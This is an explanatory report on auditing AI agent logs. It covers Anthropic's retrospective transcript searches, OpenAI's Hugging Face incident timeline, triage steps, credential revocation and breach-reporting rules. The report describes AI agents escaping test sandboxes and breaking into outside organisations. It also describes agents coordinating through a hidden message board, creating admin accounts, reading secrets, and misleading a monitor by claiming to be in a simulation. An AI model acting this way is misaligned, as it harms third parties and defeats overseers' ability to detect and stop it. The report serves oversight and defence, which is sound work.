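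A reviewer can compare the agent's account with independent records. *AgentSpy* (2026) records the requests that the agent and the programs it starts make to the operating system. These records can show which files a program opened during a step that the trace records as a single tool call. For the invoice agent, the mail server's log can serve as a similar independent record.

People should check the flags and a random sample of the sessions the language model cleared. A plausible explanation can mislead people too, so they should compare the task with the independent records and reach a first verdict before reading the agent's reasoning.

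## How are months of old logs searched, and what does the search miss?

An auditor can also run these detection methods on logs from months ago to find misuse that earlier monitoring missed. Such a retrospective search may have to cover millions of records, almost all of them harmless, and often nobody has a complete list of where the logs are. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into all of these problems in 2026.

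### Three incidents in two days

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have had internet access. On the first day, Anthropic found transcripts that showed possible internet access and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day, it had identified three incidents.

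All three incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, the firm that also ran the Gemini test. Claude's task was to find information hidden on a fictional organisation's machine. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The incidents involved three models and six runs, and in four of the runs Claude reached the same company.

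The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations. It reached two of the organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic says Irregular hadn't known about the open connection before the review either, so Anthropic's search may well have prompted Irregular's late-July warning to Google.

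Anthropic calls the review proactive, although it began only after a competitor's disclosure. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for months and took two days to find. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A 5% sample would have had about a one in four chance of including at least one of the six runs.

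### A batch missing from the search

Anthropic had relied on an agentic search to disclose the incidents quickly. In this kind of search, an AI agent generally decides for itself which records to open and what to look for. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, from runs in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic scanned them and found a fourth incident, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered another organisation's systems in January, during one of Irregular's exercises. The incident had gone unnoticed for six to eight months, longer than any of the cases described earlier.

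A search can miss misuse because the detector fails to flag a record that shows it, or because the search never included that record. The January incident seems to have been missed for the second reason, since Anthropic found it once it scanned the right transcripts. The two causes are a little hard to separate here, because the agentic search may also have helped decide which transcripts to include.

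A search can miss misuse because it leaves out the relevant transcripts or because the detector doesn't recognise the misuse in them. Anthropic limited its July review to runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the incidents happened because people were wrong about which environments had a connection. It is safer to include every run and use the records to determine which ones reached the internet. Anthropic's next search came closer to doing that.

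### 481 million transcripts

After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The search covered all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It also covered environments where models are trained by trial and error, and logs of subagents, which are agents started by another agent.

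The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numerical addresses of machines on the open internet). It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The first stage tested for something that a break-in at an outside organisation requires, rather than for the break-in itself, so it took little compute. The median time per call in Shavit's test was 3.6 seconds. At that rate per transcript, reviewing all 481 million transcripts one at a time would take 55 years, while reviewing 9.2 million would take about a year. With 1,000 reviews running at once, the times fall to 20 days and 9 hours respectively. The real times were probably longer, because a transcript can contain hundreds of calls.

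This kind of first stage can also miss an agent's misuse of a system on its company's own network, because the transcript may contain no public address. It could therefore have missed the invoice agent's search of the manager's mailbox.

Three of the four incidents came from the July review and the fourth from the missed batch, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The 481 million transcripts added no new case of that severity, so the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* is misleading. The article is more reliable when it points out that duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it, and that almost no other developer could search on this scale.

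Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the search would have found others. A search that catches half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the incidents when it designed the search, and all four came from the same partner's exercises.

The result of the earlier search covers only incidents of "similar or worse severity". On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four more kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic had discovered these cases in late September, according to a White House statement quoted by Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. They don't contradict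 the earlier result, because Anthropic considers them significantly less severe. But severity is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic had already changed its assessment of the first three incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude had written that it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that assessment after concluding that Claude's reasoning had been biased.

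### Has anyone else checked?

These findings are Anthropic's own. Anthropic has signed an eight-week, extendable agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. If the work started by 9 September, when Anthropic announced the agreement, the first eight weeks ended by 4 November.

METR has published two other assessments of Anthropic since then, but neither is that investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on a report Anthropic wrote in August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that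 the acceleration assessment is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

Outsiders may be unable to check the evidence behind even a published investigation. In the assessment of research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

### Why rare misuse needs a second stage

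Suppose a company searches 10 million old tool calls, of which 100 are misuse. The first stage catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags one harmless call in 1,000. The second stage reviews only the flagged calls. It catches 90% of the misuse among them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless calls.

| | Misuse | Harmless calls | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 100 | 9,999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
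| Still flagged after the second stage | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |

The first stage is very accurate by most standards, yet more than 99% of its flags are false. If a person needs five minutes per flag, reading them all would take about 840 hours. The second stage cuts this to about 15 hours but misses nine or ten more real cases.

The rarer misuse is, the larger the share of flags that are false. If only one of the 10 million calls were misuse, the same two stages would still leave about 100 false flags, with a 14% chance of missing the one real case. After reading dozens of false flags, reviewers may also start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. In the original example with 100 real cases, if reviewers recognised 90% of those that were flagged, the company would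 confirm about 77.

The second stage reviews only what the first one flags, so it can't recover anything the first stage missed. The first stage should therefore flag too much rather than too little. Raising its recall from 95% to 99% would be worth doubling its false flags to 20,000. After the second stage, the company would have about 89 real cases and 200 false flags, a gain of three or four real cases for about eight hours of extra reading.

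### When both stages make the same mistakes

The figure of 86 assumes that the two stages err independently, so the second stage is equally likely to recognise a misuse call whether or not the first stage flagged it. This assumption makes little difference to how many real cases the search finds. The first stage misses five and the second would miss ten, so the search would find 85 if these were all different calls and 90 if the second stage's ten included the first stage's five.

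Independence matters much more for the false flags. The second stage may flag a harmless call, such as the quarterly export for the tax adviser, for the same reason the first stage did. If the second stage wrongly kept 20% of the harmless calls flagged by the first, instead of 1%, about 2,000 false flags would remain, and precision would fall from 46% to 4%. The company should measure the second stage's false-positive rate on calls the first stage has flagged, not on ordinary ones.

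A more serious problem arises when both stages miss the same kind of misuse and the company's tests don't cover it. If neither stage can detect 20 of the 100 misuse calls, and the quoted rates hold only for the other 80, the search finds about 68 cases and misses 32. It still returns about 168 flags, 68 of them real, and nothing in those results suggests that a whole category is missing.

An agent's false claim that it was in a simulation misled Anthropic's monitor, and a similar claim could mislead both stages of a search if both read the agent's reasoning. The first stage of the search of 481 million transcripts was less exposed to this, because a public address remains in a tool call regardless of what the agent wrote about it. The second stage relied on Claude, which may be easier to mislead.

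It helps if the two stages look at different evidence. In the January incident, the agent tried to abandon its task at least eight times, a sign that didn't depend on internet access. The first-stage software could also test for repeated attempts to stop, and pass on any transcript that met either test.

### Estimating what the search missed

A company can estimate how many cases a search misses by planting known cases and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 45 of 50, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%. Suppose the same search also found 86 real cases. The estimated total is then 86 divided by 0.9, or about 96, so the search probably missed about ten. The ends of the interval give a range of about 4 to 23 missed cases. Planting 200 cases and finding 180 would narrow the recall interval to about 85% to 93%.

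The planted cases have to go through both stages, and the people tuning the detectors shouldn't know what they look like. The company also needs a separate list of them so that nobody later mistakes one for a real incident. The main weakness of planted cases is that they cover only the kinds of misuse somebody thought of. Anthropic admits that its tests before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its scope. Planted cases written before July might well have had the same gap.

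Reading a random sample of unflagged records can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody thought of. If a reader who never misses anything finds no misuse in 3,000 records, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, because at that rate a sample of 3,000 would contain no misuse only 5% of the time. This limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. If the reader recognises only half of the misuse, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

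This 0.1% limit allows for up to 10,000 calls with misuse among 10 million. In the example, the search missed only 14 or 15, and a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 0.4% chance of including any of them. The first stage of Anthropic's search left about 472 million transcripts unflagged, so a clean sample of 3,000 would have allowed for up to 472,000 transcripts with misuse.

Reading 3,000 calls is more useful where misuse is more likely. In the example, the second stage rejected about 9,900 calls, including nine or ten real cases. Reading 3,000 of these would find about three real cases on average, with a 97% chance of finding at least one. The company could also sample unflagged calls that sent data outside the company. If there were 20,000 of those and a sample of 3,000 contained no misuse, the 20,000 would probably include fewer than 20 cases.

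A company that has run two searches can compare their results to estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose one finds 40 confirmed cases and the other 30, with 24 in common. The first search found 24 of the second's 30, which suggests that its recall is 80% and that there are about 50 cases in total. Together the searches found 46, so they missed about four. This works only if the searches are independent. If both tend to miss the same kinds of cases, their results will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

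To find missing logs, a company has to compare its log inventory with independent records of what ran. None of the methods above would have revealed Anthropic's missing batch if the company had applied them only to the transcripts in its July search. For the invoice agent, the login service might show 260 tokens issued over the year while the log store holds only 248 traces. The company should then find out what happened on the other 12 nights. It can also check the model provider's bill, because an unlisted run will still have used credits.

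The inventory should also include logs held by partners. Irregular built the environments involved in Anthropic's incidents, and Anthropic says that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. A company can test part of its inventory by having a test agent stage misuse in a dummy account. If no record of the misuse reaches the search, the problem is in log collection rather than the detector.

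### When to search again

A disclosure by another organization is a good reason to search old logs again, because it may describe misuse that nobody had thought to look for. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic urged other AI companies to review their own evaluations. By the end of August, METR had done an initial scan of its evaluations and reported no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

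A better detector is another reason to search old logs, but the company should first test it on cases that the old one missed. For Anthropic, the obvious test is the Claude Mythos 5 run that misled its monitor. If the improved monitor catches that transcript, it makes sense to run it on others that the old version cleared. Flags that people dismissed should be rechecked first, because there are few of them and some dismissals may have been wrong.

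The company should also search again when it finds logs that an earlier search didn't include, or when someone outside reports a problem. An outside report often gives a date and an address, so the auditor can look up the matching record, then search the other logs for the same credential, recipient or text.

But a company can't count on receiving such a report. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police system flagged the message as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the department's Real-Time Crime Center. According to the department's account in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on 28 September. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it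 unacceptable. A search for break-ins could easily miss a case like this, because any visitor to the site may submit a tip.

Repeat searches take less work if the company keeps the first stage's results. A new search for unwanted form submissions on outside websites could start with the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, instead of all 481 million. A search for misuse inside the company's own network would need a new first stage. Either search can go back only as far as the company has kept its logs.

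## What must happen after a flag?

A flag ends the detection lag only when somebody recognises the activity as misuse. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had at least three warnings before its agents entered Hugging Face, and after each one the agents kept working or soon resumed.

### Three warnings before the break-in

OpenAI was training and testing agents that were supposed to work separately. Some of them were attempting ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents could install software from an internal package server, and in May they started using that server as a message board. The table combines OpenAI's August technical report with its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

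| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Responders found an unauthorised administrator account, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
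| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to the package server | Responders began stopping the evaluation and made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, less than a week after OpenAI restarted the evaluations.

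The on-call staff who responded on 27 June knew which evaluation was responsible and that its agents were communicating. OpenAI doesn't explain why they let the evaluation continue. Perhaps suspicious network activity looked normal for agents whose task was hacking, much as a thief's traffic looked normal to METR.

The response on 5 July was more thorough, but it dealt with the route the agents had used and not with their behaviour. By 8 July the agents had found another way to the internet and set up a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response were unaware of the old board or its significance, although other responders had identified it eight days earlier. A single register of flags, searchable by agent, credential and system, would make such mistakes less likely.

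Even after the alert that led to the discovery, which came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, at 14:43, agents started reading 956 stored secrets, including some that belonged to OpenAI's own monitoring tool.

### How much outsiders could check

This chronology is OpenAI's own. The outside review by Wijk and colleagues confirms the scale of the attack: roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined in. But OpenAI set the dates the reviewers could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned fixes. The reviewers saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt on 6 July, and no board messages from the ten days before the rebuild. So no independent reviewer has published an examination of why staff let the June run continue.

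The reviewers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack used the same model, and the reviewers could not rule out that it misled them.

Casar fairly objects that the dates excluded both the message boards in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. His statement that OpenAI allowed evaluations to continue after both early alerts is less precise, because OpenAI paused some of them for about two days in July.

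Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report includes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. OpenAI's shorter account does quote the models. The employees' reasoning is the more serious omission, since the monitoring tool had worked on 27 June and people decided to carry on.

There may have been earlier warnings too. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a summary of a New York Times investigation. According to that summary, two employees told executives months before the incident that new models were not being properly monitored during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time. The newspaper saw the emails, but the employees remain anonymous.

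Later reviews may go deeper, since OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A restriction like that could make it hard to report why staff ignored an alert.

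### Triage for the invoice agent

Suppose a check on the morning of Tuesday 6 October flags call 614, in which the invoice agent exported the supplier table. The auditor must then decide whether the export was misuse and limit any damage. Six steps cover most cases.

1. Confirm the record in a second log. The database log should show 2,140 rows going to the agent, and the mail log should show whether the email left the company. If the mail server rejected it, the case is less urgent.
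2. Identify the credential and everyone who used it. The record names key 19 and token 8c41. The auditor lists every login with key 19 and looks for any without a matching agent trace.
3. Compare the action with the task. The schedule asked the agent to reconcile invoices, and no tax file was due. The auditor should check this with the clerk by phone, because anyone controlling the agent might be able to read office mail.
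4. Preserve the evidence. The auditor copies the trace, the logs, the hostile invoice and the agent's settings to a store the agent can't reach, and suspends automatic deletion.
5. Contain the misuse. This means suspending the agent, its schedule and its credentials, and blocking the address that received the file.
6. Search for the same pattern elsewhere. Another agent may have read the same invoice, and the same recipient may appear in older logs.

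The order of steps 4 and 5 depends on whether the misuse is ongoing. Resetting the agent's machine might stop an intruder, but it could also erase files and running programs that no log recorded. Copying everything first gives the intruder more time. The company can often avoid this choice by disconnecting the machine from the network and leaving it switched on until the copying finishes. If the company can't isolate the machine and data is still leaving, it should stop the loss before copying anything.

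OpenAI's response shows why somebody also has to read the evidence before work resumes. In July, responders kept the old package server's storage, but the rebuilt server started without the message board. The stored copy presumably still contained the messages, yet the evaluations restarted before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. Two weeks later, responders found Hugging Face credentials in preserved files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack.

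The evidence should include notes of who decided what, and when. State attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, and Alabama's has subpoenaed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### Why revoking one token may not end access

Token 8c41 expires after an hour anyway. Revoking it helps only if the intruder has no other way in.

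| What may still work | Why | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The key behind the token | It can obtain a new token immediately | Revoke key 19 and all tokens issued from it |
| A refresh token, which obtains new tokens without another login | It usually lasts much longer than an ordinary token | Revoke it separately |
| The revoked token itself | Some systems check a token's signature without asking the login service whether it is still valid | Block it at those systems, or keep token lifetimes short |
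| Other keys the intruder copied | They have no connection to the revoked token | Replace every secret the credential could reach |
| New accounts | They have their own passwords or keys | Remove accounts and permissions created since the misuse began |
| A stolen signing key | Its holder can make tokens that look genuine | Replace the signing key and reject tokens signed with the old one |

An auditor who revokes only the access token named in the log could overlook the refresh token and leave it working. Under RFC 7009, the internet standard for revoking OAuth tokens, a login service may revoke the refresh token along with the access token, but it doesn't have to. Revoking the refresh token should also end the access tokens issued under the same permission, if the service supports this.

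OpenAI's responders had to deal with several of these problems at once. On 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The day before, agents in a separate run had found a signing key left over from earlier activity and used it to create a new administrator credential. With that key, the agents could have replaced any credential that OpenAI revoked, so OpenAI had to invalidate the key itself.

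The company should ideally close all known routes together, because an intruder who loses one token may quickly switch to another. But it shouldn't let a theft continue for hours while it finishes listing the routes. Afterwards, it should try the old credentials on each system to make sure they fail. Key 19 then works like a decoy credential, and any later attempt to log in with it may reveal who has a copy.

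### Who can stop the agent?

Somebody on call must be able to suspend the invoice agent at 2 a.m. without waiting for approval, or software must suspend it automatically and let a person decide whether to restart it.

A rough calculation can show whether to pause before the facts are clear. If a pause costs $200 in late work and would prevent $3,800 of harm if the flag is real, pausing is cheaper whenever the chance of misuse is above 200/3,800, or about 5%. In the earlier search of 10 million calls, flags from the first stage had only a 0.9% chance of being misuse and wouldn't justify a pause, while those from the second stage had a 46% chance and would.

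The person who decides how to respond to a flag should not be someone whose deadline depends on the agent. The emails that The New York Times described concern this conflict, although they were about monitoring in general rather than a particular alert.

Stopping one run may also leave others going. If nobody suspends the schedule, the invoice agent will start again the next night. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work using the model family mainly responsible for the attack, but they later found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July. A company can test its procedure by staging a false alarm and measuring the time from the alert to the agent's last recorded call.

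### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alert. According to its August report, it aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

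The second rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June, if the alert had counted as serious enough. Staff needed a reason to stop the run then, whereas now they would need proof that the alert was false to keep it going. On 19 July, if staff had used both half-hours in full, the pause would have come by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents started reading the stored secrets. Staff have to meet these limits under pressure, and OpenAI has not published how often they do.

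The time before an alert also adds to the delay. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, in which checks that need little compute pass suspicious activity to more thorough ones. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that, for its most advanced training runs, OpenAI now reviews an agent's work at the end of each turn and is moving towards reviews no more than 30 minutes apart. With that interval and the two 30-minute limits, an agent could have around 90 minutes before a pause, plus the time the reviews take. That is much faster than in July but far too slow to stop a five-minute theft from a key store. For sensitive work, OpenAI also compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person, which automates the auditor's second-log check.

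In August, OpenAI claimed that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it did not describe any test of this at the time. In October, it reported replaying the recorded behaviour through its monitors. In the replay, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

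The replay is weak evidence. OpenAI ran it, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the result. OpenAI had also improved its monitors using what it learned from this same incident, so we should expect them to recognise it. The result also depends on what counts as an escape. OpenAI's timeline records unauthorised internet access just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face, so the replay presumably counts from a later event on 9 July. Most importantly, the replay can't show what people would have done with the warning. OpenAI was not running these monitors on the July evaluations, but its staff received other alerts and let the work continue.

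A real case from September is more convincing because it tested the human response as well as the alert, though it is only one case. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. Someone began reviewing the flag three minutes later, and OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days.

### Whom to notify, and by when

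Once triage confirms misuse, the company may have a legal duty to report it. Which duties apply depends on the company, the data and the place, and the reporting deadline runs from a different event under each law. These are some of the main duties in the EU and the US.

| Rule and start date | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law (GDPR), May 2018 | Organisations responsible for personal data | Becoming aware of a breach | 72 hours to the authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely; affected people without undue delay if the risk is high |
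| EU NIS2 directive, October 2024 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours |
| EU financial-sector rules (DORA), January 2025 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
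| US securities rules, December 2023 | Companies listed in the US | Deciding that an incident is material to investors | Four business days |
| California breach law, as amended from January 2026 | Businesses holding certain personal data about residents | Discovering or being told of a breach | 30 days to affected residents |
| California frontier AI law, January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced AI models | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

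A flag by itself doesn't normally start the GDPR deadline for reporting a breach, which runs from when the organisation becomes aware of one. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the law, treats an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data. The Board allows a short investigation first but expects it to begin promptly, so an organisation can't safely delay the deadline by leaving flags unread.

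In the invoice case, the table probably includes the names and bank details of some self-employed suppliers, which are personal data. If the auditor confirms the leak at 11 a.m. on Tuesday, the company has until about 11 a.m. on Friday to notify the authority. The GDPR lets it supply information in stages, so it can notify before it knows everything. Stolen bank details can lead to fraudulent payments, so the company should probably warn those suppliers straight away. Its contracts may require it to tell the other suppliers too. If an outside firm runs the agent and handles the data on the company's behalf, that firm must tell the company without undue delay.

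None of these rules clearly requires an agent's operator to tell another organisation that the agent has entered its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it made the link but took 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. California's AI law may not cover such intrusions either, since most of the incidents it defines involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. Casar asked whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency about the Hugging Face attack, and he says OpenAI's reply named none.

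OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour, sets out how the company will investigate and disclose such cases. The framework is voluntary, so an organisation whose systems an agent has entered can't use it to enforce a deadline.
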